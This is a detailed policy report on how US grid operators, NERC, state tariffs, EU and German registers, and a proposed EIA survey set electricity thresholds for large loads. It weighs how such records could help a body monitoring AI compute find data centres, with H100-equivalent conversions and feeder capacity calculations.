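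ISO New England's voltage threshold is slightly lower than FERC's. Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) gives it as more than 60 kilovolts, so a 60 MW data centre on a 69-kilovolt line would count in New England but not under FERC's suggested definition. The word "gross" could also matter, because it normally means demand before subtracting the output of the customer's own generators. If it does here, a site could not drop below the threshold just by producing some of its own power. An application costs $50,000, plus a $150,000 deposit for the study, which should discourage some speculative requests.

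MISO is the only one of the five in the table with a separate class for computing. *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026) reports that MISO defines "computational loads" as large loads with at least 25 MW of demand from information technology equipment. The class allows MISO to apply some reliability requirements only to data centres. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, 25 MW would power roughly 25,000 H100s.

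The 25 MW test applies only to sites that are already large loads, which means more than 50 MW in total. A dedicated 50 MW data centre would typically have about 38 MW of computing equipment, using Epoch AI's ratio of 1.3 between total facility power and computing power, so it would easily pass the 25 MW test. The test mainly separates data centres from factories, and decides the status of mixed sites such as a factory campus with a data hall. A 40 MW data centre with 30 MW of servers would not be a computational load, but it would be if MISO applied only the 25 MW test.

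Several operators also want to publish more, mostly about costs. NYISO would post summaries of grid upgrades, MISO proposes a public dashboard, and SPP would make its transmission expansion plan searchable. FERC asked for this transparency so that other customers could see who was paying for new lines. A researcher might be able to use the published information to locate a large site, since a new substation has a location and a size. The tenant's name and the purpose of the load would have to come from other sources.

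### PJM's Large Load Registry

PJM's region has more data centre construction than any other, and two groups that commented on the federal proposal said it was expected to host as much as 70 percent of future US development. PJM has no queue for load connections. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026), PJM relies on load-serving entities, the companies that supply customers with power, to report expected large loads for its long-term forecast. On 29 September, 12 utilities presented that year's requests, most of them for data centres.

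PJM wanted a more permanent list. In a June draft, PJM (2026) proposed a public Large Load Registry for customers with a peak of 50 MW or more at each delivery point or point of interconnection. Its website would have shown, for every large load:

- the utility and power supplier responsible for it;
- a description of the load;
- the part of PJM's territory where it is;
- its delivery point and size in megawatts;
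- the date it enters service;
- any relevant state programme, such as one for loads that bring their own new power supply.

New sites would have had to register before entering service. Sites in service before 1 June 2027 would have had until 1 March 2027. This would have been an unusually good public source for finding AI clusters, because it would have covered existing sites as well as new ones, and "description of large load" might have distinguished a data centre from a steel mill. It might not have named the data centre's owner, because the named customer would typically have been the utility or supplier.

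The draft also applied the threshold to each delivery point separately, so a campus with three 30 MW buildings, each with its own connection, would apparently have stayed off the list despite drawing 90 MW in total.

By August, PJM had fixed that problem but made the register much less public. PJM's 13 August filing to FERC (PJM, 2026) defines a large load as one with a cumulative peak of at least 50 MW at a single electrical site behind one or more points of interconnection. Affiliated facilities within a one-mile radius count together, so the three buildings would be one 90 MW load if they were affiliated and within that radius. The rule depends on knowing who owns or controls each building, so it would work best if every applicant had to disclose its parent company and tenants. Affiliated sites further apart would still count as separate loads. For monitoring, one remedy would be to record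 the common owner of every site in the region and add up the load by company, whatever the distance between sites.

PJM would make the individual records available to states, transmission owners, distribution utilities, power suppliers, FERC and PJM's independent market monitor. Other bodies could get access only under PJM's confidentiality rules. The public would see aggregated data, as far as those rules allow. PJM's filing does not present this as a response to objections from data centre companies, and the fuller public version may simply have been hard to reconcile with existing protections for customer data. Much as in Texas, the data would exist, but an AI monitoring body would need legal permission to see it.

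Support for some kind of register was broad. In a July poll of interested parties, 82 percent of the 66 respondents agreed that registration was necessary to allocate the cost of new power supply to data centres. Seven of ten proposals from these parties included a register. The poll question was about cost, so the result is weak evidence that the same companies would support sharing the data for other purposes.

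#### What survived FERC's review

The register was part of a larger PJM plan that would also have required new large loads without matching new generation to reduce their demand before other customers in a shortage. On 9 October, FERC rejected most of the plan but left the register in place. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC found the curtailment rules intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reported that the register would start on Monday 12 October and that utilities would have to report customers that use large amounts of electricity at a single site.

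PJM had expected this legal difficulty. Its June draft replaced mandatory load reductions with a register, partly to avoid litigation over PJM's authority, but PJM brought back a form of load reduction in August. FERC's decision suggests that a duty to report large loads is easier to defend legally than a federal rule about which customers to cut off first. This supports the case for having grid operators collect more information, but FERC judged the register as a tool for running the power system, so a field on AI chips would need its own justification.

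It is less clear how complete the register will be. Under the August plan, the power supplier had the first duty to submit data, and the distribution utility had to add whatever information it believed "appropriate to facilitate an accurate Large Load Registry". PJM considered the utility's contribution necessary because utilities already hold much of the information. But that duty was in the same part of the tariff as the curtailment service that FERC rejected, so it may not have survived in that form.

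PJM's operating agreement already requires distribution utilities to provide load forecasts, customer tracking and other data PJM needs to administer its rules. Customers of its transmission network must also describe the load at each delivery point and give a ten-year forecast. PJM could use these requirements to check the register against utility accounts. A fixed list of fields, including the end user, the tenant and the type of load, would be more reliable than letting each utility decide what is appropriate.

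#### Using the register as a baseline

Under PJM's November filing, the register would also record a baseline for each existing large load's current service, and PJM would study any request to increase that service. If a site grew from 80 to 150 MW, a change the Texas triggers can miss, PJM would have to study the extra 70 MW. The baseline would also help a monitoring body notice when an old data centre was becoming much larger.

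PJM would do the studies as part of a new "Fast Energization" process, which would consider requests from generators and large loads together over 12 months. PJM wants some changes to take effect on 16 March 2027, but has not set a date for this process. It expects the first application window to open in late November 2027. Until then, the register can list sites, but PJM will have no regional queue like ERCOT's.

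The November filing also includes a 50 MW limit on how much on-site generation a retail customer can subtract from its grid demand. This limit is separate from the 50 MW size threshold.

### New York's proximity test

NYISO's proposed Large Load Integration Procedures would apply to commercial or industrial loads of 50 MW or more at a single site or in close proximity. Under Holland & Knight's description, sites are in close proximity only if they meet all three of these conditions:

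- they are within two miles of each other;
- they are within two electrical buses of each other;
- they are in the same capacity region, one of the areas NYISO uses to make sure it has enough power supply.

The test combines physical distance with distance on the network. Two buildings on opposite sides of a road can connect to different parts of the grid and may affect it quite separately, while sites some distance apart can draw on the same substation. The three 30 MW buildings from the earlier example would count as a 90 MW load if they were half a mile apart on neighbouring buses in one capacity region. If they were just as close but connected many buses apart, NYISO would presumably treat them as three separate loads, each below the threshold.

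PJM's test uses affiliation and a one-mile radius. NYISO's conditions, as Holland & Knight list them, do not mention ownership, so two unrelated companies with neighbouring 30 MW data centres might count together. This suits a network study, since the network must carry the combined load whoever owns it, but it would be less helpful for a list of AI developers because one record could combine several companies. NYISO could keep the proximity test for its studies and record each building's owner and demand separately.

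FERC used a similar idea in its June order, though for a different purpose. It called a load "electrically proximate" to a power plant if their combined effect on the grid would be about the same as if they shared a substation. Its example was a load no more than two substations away.

New York's proposal would also replace the older rule, which sets thresholds of 10 MW at high voltage and 80 MW at lower voltages. NYISO (2025) cited an updated version of its study procedure in its November comments to FERC.

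A 30 MW data centre on a 138-kilovolt line needs a NYISO study today. The data centre will no longer need one if the new procedures fully replace the old ones and NYISO adds no separate process for smaller loads. A 60 MW load at a lower voltage might enter the process for the first time, as long as the final rule has no voltage condition that excludes it. To avoid losing information on smaller sites, NYISO could keep a simple notification at 10 MW and reserve full studies for loads above 50 MW.

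### SPP's lower threshold for lower voltages

SPP had less to change, since FERC had approved its process for "high impact large loads" in early 2026 and praised it in the June order. The threshold drops from 50 to 10 MW at lower voltages because a 10 MW load adds little to a high-voltage line but could take up a third or more of a feeder's capacity.

New York's older rule, by contrast, covers more small loads at high voltage. SPP's approach has an advantage for monitoring because many mid-sized data centres connect to lower-voltage lines.

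SPP's rules also require market participants (the companies that trade power in its market) to register these loads. According to PJM's June draft, FERC accepted separate telemetry and billing for SPP's conditional service on the grounds that it would improve SPP's view of the system. SPP may therefore have an individual record of a 10 MW site, where another operator would see only the total for a substation. However, the company supplying the power registers the load, and the purpose of registration is to operate the market and the grid.

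In November, SPP proposed additions to this framework. One is a flexible service for loads that agree to use no power when the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour. Another limits how much other customers pay for a large load's grid upgrades. SPP asked FERC to end the case against it without imposing further rules, so the 10 MW threshold has a good chance of remaining in force.

### Registration with NERC

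NERC keeps a register of companies that own or operate important parts of the power system, such as generators and transmission lines. Registered companies must comply with the reliability standards for their role and can face audits and penalties. A company stays registered for as long as it meets the criteria, whereas an interconnection study ends once an operator has decided how to connect a site.

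NERC had already been looking at large loads before FERC's June orders. In September 2025, it issued recommendations on how the industry should study, connect and operate them. A NERC paper in March 2026 then examined gaps in existing practices and standards. Its criteria for registering data centres went through two main versions:

| Draft | Minimum size | Minimum voltage |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 20 MW | 60 kilovolts |
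| August 2026 | 50 MW | 100 kilovolts |

The April levels resembled NERC's thresholds for smaller wind farms, solar farms and batteries, which must register if they have a capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (a unit close to the megawatt) and connect at 60 kilovolts or more. The August version was closer to the traditional limit of NERC's work, the bulk electric system, which NERC generally defines as starting at 100 kilovolts.

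In July, between the two drafts, FERC ordered NERC to develop the rule changes "necessary for the registration of computational load entities", as quoted in PJM's August filing. The same order dealt with reliability standards for connecting these loads, but it did not itself register any data centres. The rule changes went to a ballot in October and were filed in November. The 50 MW threshold is still a proposal because changes to NERC's registration rules need FERC's approval.

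Raising both numbers at once removes more sites than raising either alone. The next table applies the main rules to four new data centres without on-site generators.

| Data centre | FERC's suggestion | SPP, in force | NYISO, older rule | NERC, April draft | NERC, August draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MW at 34.5 kilovolts | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 30 MW at 138 kilovolts | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
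| 60 MW at 69 kilovolts | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 60 MW at 138 kilovolts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 60 MW site on a 69-kilovolt line could hold about 34,000 to 46,000 H100s, but NERC's August criteria exclude it solely because of its voltage. A rule that sites could meet by either size or voltage would include it, as would a separate size threshold of 60 MW or less for lower-voltage sites. New York's older rule sets a separate threshold for lower voltages, but at 80 MW it would exclude the site.

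Reliability alone is a reasonable case for a low threshold. Several medium-sized data centres can respond to the same fault in the same way, so their combined effect may be much larger than any one site's. Registering only the largest would leave engineers with poor information about the rest. A low threshold also makes it easier to compare data centres with the generators that NERC already registers.

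The argument for a higher threshold is mainly about cost and relevance. Every registered company needs compliance staff, and NERC and its regional organisations have to supervise each company. A 20 MW load on a strong part of the network may pose little risk by itself. The comments FERC cited in June were similarly divided over interconnection. DTE and ITC wanted a threshold of at least 50 MW, while the Illinois attorney general would accept one as low as 20 MW. Neither argument depends on how much AI computing a site could do. If monitoring became a goal, a brief declaration for sites of 20 to 50 MW could provide the missing records without subjecting those sites to every reliability standard.

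#### Owners, operators and access to the data

NERC's criteria distinguish the computational load site from its owner and its operator, which may be different companies. A third company may rent space in the data centre and own the chips, and a fourth may train models on them through a cloud service. Recording the owner and operator would improve on interconnection files that name only a developer or a utility, but it still might not identify the AI company. A list of tenants with more than a set amount of computing equipment would supply that information.

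Registration mainly gives NERC a company to contact and hold responsible. NERC gets technical information through the standards that apply to each registered role, so what it knows about a data centre will depend on which standards it and FERC adopt. The facts useful for reliability include the site's size, its grid connection, and how its equipment reacts when voltage or frequency changes.

NERC publishes a list of registered companies and their roles, but much of the technical information that it and its regional organisations collect is confidential. If it treats data centres the same way, the public could learn that a company owns or operates at least one site above the threshold, but not necessarily where the site is or how much power it draws. FERC, which oversees NERC, can obtain much more information than the public. An AI monitoring body would need an agreement with NERC or FERC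 to match the listed companies to individual sites.

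## Public filings and reporting duties under state, national and European law

ERCOT, PJM and NERC keep most of their information about individual sites confidential, so a researcher or foreign government without legal access has to rely on public documents. In the United States, no national size threshold makes a site's electricity record public. A site usually appears in public records when its utility asks a state regulator to approve, for example, a price, a contract or a power line. In Dominion Energy's part of Virginia, this becomes likely above about 50 MW, because a site that large usually needs a transmission line extended to it.

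The European Union has a much lower threshold, requiring data centres to report if they have at least 500 kilowatts (kW), or half a megawatt, of computing equipment. But its public database shows only totals, and about a third of eligible sites took part in the first round.

### Large-load tariffs

Several US states now have special tariffs (published prices and terms) for very large customers. These tariffs typically require long contracts, minimum monthly payments and financial security, to protect other customers from the cost of unused lines and power stations.

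The table lists the thresholds of five such rules and the number of H100s that each threshold would power, using the earlier whole-site conversions. The Oregon and Georgia figures are those commonly quoted, and anyone designing a monitoring scheme should check them against the current legal texts.

| Rule | Threshold | H100s, whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon's 2025 law | 20 MW | 11,400–15,400 |
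| AEP Ohio | 25 MW | 14,000–19,000 |
| Dominion Energy, Virginia | 25 MW | 14,000–19,000 |
| Indiana Michigan Power | 70 MW at one site, or 150 MW across a company | 40,000–54,000, or 86,000–115,000 |
| Georgia Power | 100 MW | 57,000–77,000 |

AEP Ohio and Dominion both use a 25 MW threshold, but they apply it to different groups of customers. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, in effect since July 2025, covers only new or expanding data centres. Dominion's new rate class, GS-5, starts in January 2027 and covers any customer that needs 25 MW or more, according to E&E News' *Virginia to treat data centers differently on the grid*. A list of customers on AEP Ohio's tariff would therefore contain only data centres, while a list of GS-5 customers could also include factories, so a monitoring body would need the GS-5 list to record each customer's type of use.

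The aggregation rules differ as well. If a developer puts three new 10 MW buildings at one location, AEP Ohio counts them as 30 MW, which comes under the tariff. AEP Ohio also combines the new loads of companies that are affiliated or have common ownership, but describes this only as a way of calculating the minimum charge. Three 10 MW data centres in different towns would therefore probably stay outside the tariff even if they had the same owner. They would still be in the utility's files as data centres, because AEP Ohio asks smaller ones to complete its intake form too. Adding the parent company's name to that form would let the utility total their demand.

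Utility Dive reports that Indiana Michigan Power's revised tariff applies to new or expanded facilities with a contract capacity of at least 70 MW, or 150 MW "aggregated across a company". A company with three 60 MW sites in the utility's Indiana territory would be covered because they total 180 MW, although no single site reaches 70 MW. Of the aggregation rules in this report's three best-documented tariffs, this is the closest to what a search for AI developers would need, but a utility can only add up the sites it supplies. A state regulator could add up a company's sites across all the state's utilities if each utility reported who owns its large sites.

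Indiana's 70 MW threshold came from a negotiation about costs, not about how many chips could run below it. The utility's original petition, filed in July 2024, covered customers above 150 MW. By November the utility had reached a settlement that included the 70 MW figure with the state's consumer advocate, a citizens' group, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a data centre trade association. The parties were deciding who should pay for a grid whose peak demand the utility expected to grow from 2,800 MW to more than 7,000 MW by 2030.

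The public can see the terms of these tariffs, but not which customers have signed up to them. The tariffs are more useful to a body that already has access to utility accounts, since it can ask for every customer in one rate class instead of searching all business customers by size. That list would still be incomplete, because AEP Ohio currently exempts data centres that already had service or a contract when the tariff began, although a pending rate case could change this. A one-time request for existing data centres above 25 MW would complete the list.

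Billed demand can also overstate the power a customer uses. Under AEP Ohio's tariff, a customer with 30 MW of contract capacity pays each month for at least 19.25 MW (15 MW plus 85 percent of the capacity above 25 MW), even if its machines are idle. Anyone using these accounts to estimate computing should therefore ask for metered demand.

### Contracts and permits

Some customers are too large or unusual for the standard tariff and negotiate a special contract with the utility. In many states the utility must submit that contract to the regulator for approval, which creates a public case file with a date, the utility's name and some description of the deal. The parties can usually ask the regulator to keep prices and other commercial details confidential, so the amount of public information varies by state and case. Regulators could make these files far more useful, with little commercial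 harm, by always publishing the customer's name, the county and a size range, such as 50 to 100 MW.

A permit for a new power line is often more informative, because the utility has to explain where the line will go and why it is needed. In a typical case, Dominion applied in September 2024 to build transmission facilities in Stafford County "to serve a data center customer". The Virginia State Corporation Commission issued its *Final Order* (2025) almost nine months later, in June.

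Anyone who finds the case can learn which county and utility are involved, what equipment Dominion proposed, and that the customer is a data centre, a detail that operators' own models may lack. But where the order introduces the project, it calls the company only "Customer". The name might appear elsewhere in the file or in the county's planning and property records, so the generic label is not necessarily a redaction. Still, someone searching the commission's orders for a particular AI company could miss the case.

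The commission's order on Dominion's rates has the opposite limitation, because it names organisations without linking them to sites. Virginia State Corporation Commission (2025) lists participants including Amazon Data Services, Google, Microsoft, CloudHQ, Iron Mountain Data Centers, Walmart and the US Department of Defense, which shows that these organisations cared about the price of power in Virginia. Requiring permit applications to name the end user would connect the two kinds of record.

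The Indiana case shows more directly how regulators separate public from confidential material. Benjamin Inskeep testified for the Citizens Action Coalition, the citizens' group that later joined the settlement. The testimony is public and has three attachments:

- Inskeep's record of testimony in earlier cases;
- the utility's relevant answers to questions from other parties;
- a separate set of answers labelled "Highly Confidential".

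A reader can therefore see the group's argument and some of the evidence, and knows that more exists. But the reader cannot tell from the label alone whether the withheld answers concern customers' names, megawatts, prices or something else. Regulators could fix this by requiring a public index of the type of information in each confidential attachment. A monitoring body would then know which files were worth requesting.

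Whether a utility needs a permit depends on what it has to build, often on the voltage or length of a line, and not on a fixed threshold in megawatts. A 60 MW data centre next to a substation with spare capacity may need little new equipment, while a 30 MW one far from the network may need a new line. In Dominion's area, sites below about 50 MW are less likely to lead to a case like the one in Stafford County. If every new data centre above a set size required a simple public notice, disclosure would no longer depend on construction, but the owners might resist this, judging by recent events in Texas.

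### A voluntary list in Texas

The audit that Governor Abbott ordered in August included a survey of more than 250 questions. ERCOT originally planned to publish only a combined report, but then asked the developers of more than 400 data centre projects to let it publish each project's energy use, water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), the developers of only six projects had indicated they were open to this by the morning of 3 December.

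That is less than 2 percent, although 95 percent of the projects in the audit had answered the state's questions. Most developers were evidently able and willing to give the information to the authorities, but not to everyone else. Chad Seely, a senior vice president at ERCOT, told the state utility commission that worries about revealing exact locations might partly explain the low number. ERCOT will now ask for the county instead of the coordinates, so more projects may agree before it publishes the answers in January.

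ERCOT will not publish a list of the projects that decline, so the public database will be a poor guide to how many data centres Texas has, and a site's absence from it will mean very little. Publishing the number of projects that declined in each county would help without identifying any of them.

### The European scheme

European law requires data centre owners to report regardless of their site's effect on the grid. The European Commission says the duty was introduced by the 2023 revision of the Energy Efficiency Directive. EUDCA, the European data centre industry association, says it applies to operators with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW. This counts the power demand of servers, storage and networking equipment, but not cooling.

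At about 1 kilowatt per chip, 500 kW is enough for roughly 500 H100s. The whole site would draw about 650 kW, using Epoch AI's ratio of 1.3. A threshold based on installed equipment is useful for monitoring because it still covers a half-empty or idle data centre, and because the owner's own generators change only what the site draws from the grid, not the equipment in the building.

The directive requires the data centre's name, owner, operator, municipality and start date, as well as its floor area, installed power, data traffic and stored data. It also covers energy and water use, waste heat and renewable energy. A regulation adopted in 2024 turned these into a standard set of indicators, including measures of server and storage capacity. The owner does not have to state how many AI chips the site has or who rents them. Two extra fields would cover both facts, but each would need a legal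 basis because the scheme exists to improve energy efficiency.

#### What the public can see

In principle, anyone should be able to read about individual named sites from 500 kW upwards, because the directive requires owners to publish the listed information. It makes an exception for information protected by European or national law on trade secrets and confidentiality. This exception matters a great deal in practice, because owners can regard installed power and server capacity as commercially sensitive.

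The European database itself is less open. Operators send their data either straight to it or to a national platform, if their country has one. EUDCA explains that the published figures are totals for the EU and for each member state, and the European Commission shows them on an online dashboard. A reader can use these totals to check whether a country's data centre industry is growing, but not to find an individual new cluster.

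The directive also exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. An AI agreement that covered military computing would need a separate, confidential declaration for these sites.

#### Who reported

In the first round, operators reported in 2024 on their energy use in 2023. About 770 data centres took part, roughly 36 percent of an estimated total of more than 2,000, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Well over 1,200 eligible sites therefore did not report. The exact share is uncertain because nobody had a complete list of European data centres to check the returns against.

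Some of the data that did arrive was poor. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many operators did not have sufficient or accurate data on their own sites. This probably explains some of the missing returns, and is a more ordinary reason than deliberate concealment. For example, an operator that has never metered its servers separately from its cooling can't easily report both.

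The second round, in 2025, does not seem to have solved these problems. Uptime Institute, a data centre research group, concludes in *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) that worries about confidentiality compromised that round. The Netherlands was the first member state to publish its own data. The 36 percent figure describes only the first round, not current compliance, but there is little sign that reporting is now nearly complete.

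Borderstep Institute (2025), one of the research groups that advised the Commission, recommended at least one more round of data collection and plausibility checks, along with incentives for sites below 500 kW to take part voluntarily. Plausibility checks would catch some mistakes, such as a site reporting more energy use than its installed equipment could draw, but they would not catch sites that never report.

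#### Changes in 2026

In March 2026, the European Commission (2026) asked for comments on draft rules that would use the reported information to rate data centres. It had also planned to adopt a wider package on data centre efficiency in the second quarter of the year, including work on minimum performance standards.

A rating scheme could affect visibility more than a change in the 500 kW threshold would. A public label for each data centre would show that the site existed and how well it performed, even if its full return stayed confidential. Borderstep recommended a machine-readable label that the database would generate automatically. A missing label would then give readers a reason to ask about a particular site, which a national total cannot do.

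#### Germany's lower threshold

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 requires data centre operators to submit data to a national register, with a threshold of 300 kW. A site of that size could run about 170 to 230 H100s. The threshold applies to the site's rated electrical connection, excluding backup capacity, so it covers more than the computing equipment. The European threshold of 500 kW counts only IT equipment and corresponds to about 650 kW for a whole site, more than twice the German level.

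Germany uses the register to supply data to the European scheme and to collect returns from sites too small for the European duty. Those smaller sites may not all report, even though German law requires them to. To check, the authorities could compare the register with network companies' lists of connections above 300 kW and ask the owners of sites missing from the register what they use the power for.

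### The proposed US survey

The United States has no equivalent national duty yet. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, has been trying for several years to measure how much energy data centres use. In an early pilot, it surveyed 50 facilities and received 9 responses, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A later attempt to survey cryptocurrency mines ended in a lawsuit. EIA's head, Tristan Abbey, told Reuters in March 2026 that data centres were an important part of the economy "that we don't have a lot of visibility into".

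EIA began new pilots that month in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. At the launch, EIA (2026) said it had identified 196 companies with data centres in the three regions and was asking each to report on at least one. The sample was useful for testing questions, but answers were voluntary and a company could choose to describe one data centre and leave out the others.

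EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in an April letter that the questions covered annual electricity use, the data centre's type, age and floor area, cooling, servers and on-site generation. To reduce the work involved, EIA asked each respondent only some of the questions. It planned a second group of pilots in at least three more states, and then a mandatory national survey.

The national survey reached its first formal stage on 27 November 2026. The proposal, Form EIA-872, would cover every US data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT equipment, enough for about 1,000 H100s. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) sets out the main terms:

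- EIA expects 1,400 respondents, each filing once a year.
- The first survey would take place in 2027 and collect data for the previous year.
- EIA would publish the results only as totals, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics.
- The public can comment until 26 January 2027, after which the form still needs approval from the White House budget office.

The notice does not specify whether answers would be compulsory. EIA's April letter suggests they will be, but the survey could also be voluntary. The choice may matter more than the threshold, given the results of the early pilot.

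The survey's definition of a data centre covers a whole building or a clearly separate part of one. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the proposal. Four 300 kW halls with shared cooling would therefore appear to come under the survey together, at 1.2 MW. With separate power and cooling, they might count as four small sites. EIA could close that gap by asking owners to list all their data halls at the same address.

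The confidentiality law is a harder problem for anyone who wants to use the survey to monitor AI. It generally restricts information collected under a pledge of confidentiality to statistical purposes, unless the respondent agrees to another use. A monitoring body could seek access to PJM's information under the operator's confidentiality rules, but EIA could not simply hand over an individual return. Congress would have to create a separate reporting duty or change the law, and changing the law could make companies less willing to answer questions about their energy use honestly. A separate form for AI computing would put less of EIA's statistical work at risk.

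#### A second source from utilities

Congress also passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. 商傳媒 reports that the act requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, on which electric utilities report their customers and sales each year. This rests on one news report, and EIA has yet to design the changes.

Another part of the Act covers who pays for transmission. Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* reports that this part sets no minimum electricity use and leaves FERC to decide which computing customers qualify. Some other accounts give a threshold of 20 MW. It will be unclear which smaller data centres the new pricing will affect until FERC publishes its proposed rule, which is due within 90 days of the signing.

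The change to Form 861 is a small part of the law, but it could be valuable because the utility fills in the form. If an owner left a data centre off Form EIA-872, it would go unreported only if the utility also missed it. EIA already publishes much of the Form 861 data for each utility, so the public might learn how much computing demand a utility serves, though probably not the addresses.

Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes bills from California, Washington and Wisconsin. Washington's House Bill 2515 would require owners of certain large energy users to report details of their water use, discharges and permits to the state's environment department by 31 March each year. Water data can help to confirm that a large site is running, but a data centre with a closed cooling system may use little water. Electricity use and the operator's name would be more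 dependable fields.

### Is a threshold of 500 kW workable?

FERC's suggested threshold for a large load is 50 MW, 100 times the EU's 500 kW. The EU counts only IT equipment, so the ratio is about 77 if both thresholds are expressed as whole-site load. Supporters of AI monitoring could cite Europe to argue that a government can ask for reports from much smaller sites than grid operators study. The evidence supports them on the amount of paperwork, but it does not yet show that sites submit the reports.

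The number of sites is manageable. Europe has an estimated 2,000 data centres above its threshold, and EIA expects 1,400 respondents above 1 MW in the United States. EIA estimates that reporting will cost respondents about $1.16 million a year in total, or roughly $830 each for just under nine hours' work. AEP Ohio charges at least $10,000 to study a new data centre above 25 MW. Because an annual form is much cheaper than an interconnection study, the two do not need to share a threshold in practice.

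Participation has varied much more.

| Request for information | Threshold or sample | Legal force | Share that responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early EIA pilot | 50 facilities | Pilot study | 18% |
| EU, first round | 500 kW of IT equipment | Mandatory | About 36% |
| Texas audit, 2026 | Large projects in the connection process | Ordered by the governor | 95% |

The Texas projects and the European sites differed in their incentives to report as well as in size. ERCOT had paused approvals for large data centres to start drawing power, so their developers had a strong reason to cooperate with the audit. A European operator that already had its grid connection faced no comparable delay. The figures can't separate the effect of size on reporting from the effect of what an owner stands to lose, and I expect both to matter.

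If the US survey had the same response rate as the EU's first round, EIA would receive about 500 of its 1,400 returns. At the Texas rate, it would receive 1,330. For national energy statistics, 500 returns might still be enough, because EIA could estimate the missing consumption from similar sites. Those estimates would not help find undeclared AI clusters. An owner who wanted to hide a cluster would not report it, and averages from other sites would not show where it was.

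Both the European scheme and the proposed US survey rely on owners to recognise that their sites qualify and to describe them honestly. To allow the returns to be checked against independent records, utilities could give the authority a confidential list of every account that draws more than about 650 kW, the likely demand of a site at the EU threshold. Staff would remove the obvious hospitals, supermarkets and factories, match the remaining accounts to the data centre returns, and write to the owners of any without a match. Making a new connection or an increase in supply conditional on a completed return would also give owners an incentive closer to the one Texas developers had.

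## Loads below the thresholds and loads spread across distribution feeders

A confidential list of accounts above 650 kW would have to come from distribution utilities, because grid operators rarely have separate entries for loads that small, or even for a 10 MW data centre. But the account records are spread across thousands of utilities, which must usually keep them confidential and may not know what the customer uses the power for.

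### How much one feeder can carry

Most feeders carry three-phase power, which is alternating current on three conductors. A feeder's capacity depends on its voltage and on how much current its conductors can take without overheating:

capacity = √3 × voltage × current

Here, "voltage" means the voltage between any two of the conductors. With voltage in kilovolts and current in thousands of amperes, the formula gives the capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA). EEPower's *Primary Distribution Systems*, an engineering guide, gives 600 amperes as one utility's practical limit for a feeder. At that current, a 12.47-kilovolt feeder can carry 1.732 × 12.47 × 0.6, or about 13 MVA, and a 34.5-kilovolt feeder can carry about 36 MVA.

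The usable megawatts are slightly lower than the MVA because part of the current moves back and forth between the grid and the customer's equipment without doing useful work. The power factor is the ratio of megawatts to MVA. The table assumes 600 amperes and a power factor of 0.95.

| Feeder voltage | Capacity (MVA) | Usable power (MW) | Usable power at 75% loading (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.47 kilovolts | 13.0 | 12.3 | 9.2 |
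| 13.8 kilovolts | 14.3 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
| 25 kilovolts | 26.0 | 24.7 | 18.5 |
| 34.5 kilovolts | 35.9 | 34.1 | 25.5 |

Utilities plan to load feeders below their limits so that, when a line fails, crews can switch its customers to neighbouring feeders. Voltage also drops along a feeder, so a long one can have low voltage before its conductors overheat. The U.S. Army's *TM 5-811-1/AFJMAN 32-1080*, a design manual for electricity supply, gives a load of 11.4 MW for a 13.8-kilovolt overhead line and 28.9 MW for a 35-kilovolt one, at 530 amperes and a power factor of 0.9. Some of the manual's other values assume circuits about 75 percent loaded, the level used in the last column of the table.

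A 10 MW data centre would therefore use about all the planned capacity of a 12.47- or 13.8-kilovolt feeder, and the utility might build a dedicated feeder for it. No feeder in the table can carry 50 MW. A site that size would need at least two feeders at 34.5 kilovolts or five at 12.47, so a direct connection to the transmission system is often simpler. Any customer on a single feeder is well below the 50 and 75 MW thresholds that PJM and ERCOT use. The main exceptions are SPP's 10 MW threshold for lower voltages and ERCOT's 25 MW modelling threshold, which a load on one feeder can reach.

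### How a customer becomes part of a substation total

Suppose a substation has two 40 MVA transformers and six 12.47-kilovolt feeders. Together the feeders could carry 78 MVA, but the utility wants one transformer to be able to supply everyone if the other fails, so it limits the total to 40 MVA. Homes, shops and a factory already use 28 MW at the summer peak, or about 29.5 MVA. A new 10 MW data centre raises the total to 38 MW, or 40 MVA, and uses up all the spare capacity.

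This is a major change for the distribution utility, because the next large customer at that substation will need a new transformer. It is a small change for the grid operator, because 10 MW is about 0.01 percent of the record peak demand in Texas. The operator's engineers need to know that the substation now draws 38 MW, but they can usually study the transmission lines that supply it without knowing how that load divides among customers.

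ERAG's *Multiregional Modeling Working Group (MMWG) Procedural Manual* (2026) describes how this works across the Eastern Interconnection, the connected grid that covers most of the United States and Canada east of the Rocky Mountains. ERAG, a group of the region's reliability organisations, oversees a new set of network models every year, each with a forecast of the load at every bus. Software then calculates the voltages and power flows that balance supply and demand at each bus. ERAG accepts a solution with a mismatch of up to 1 MW per bus, and the servers for about 1,000 H100s draw no more than that.

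Utilities and planners supply the forecasts under NERC standard MOD-032-1. Snohomish PUD (2023), a public utility in Washington state, lists the minimum data that the standard requires. For load, these are the "aggregated demand", given as real power and reactive power (the part that does no useful work, measured in megavars), and whether the load is in service. The entry for the example substation could be as short as "38 MW, 12.5 megavars, in service", and would not mention the data centre or its size.

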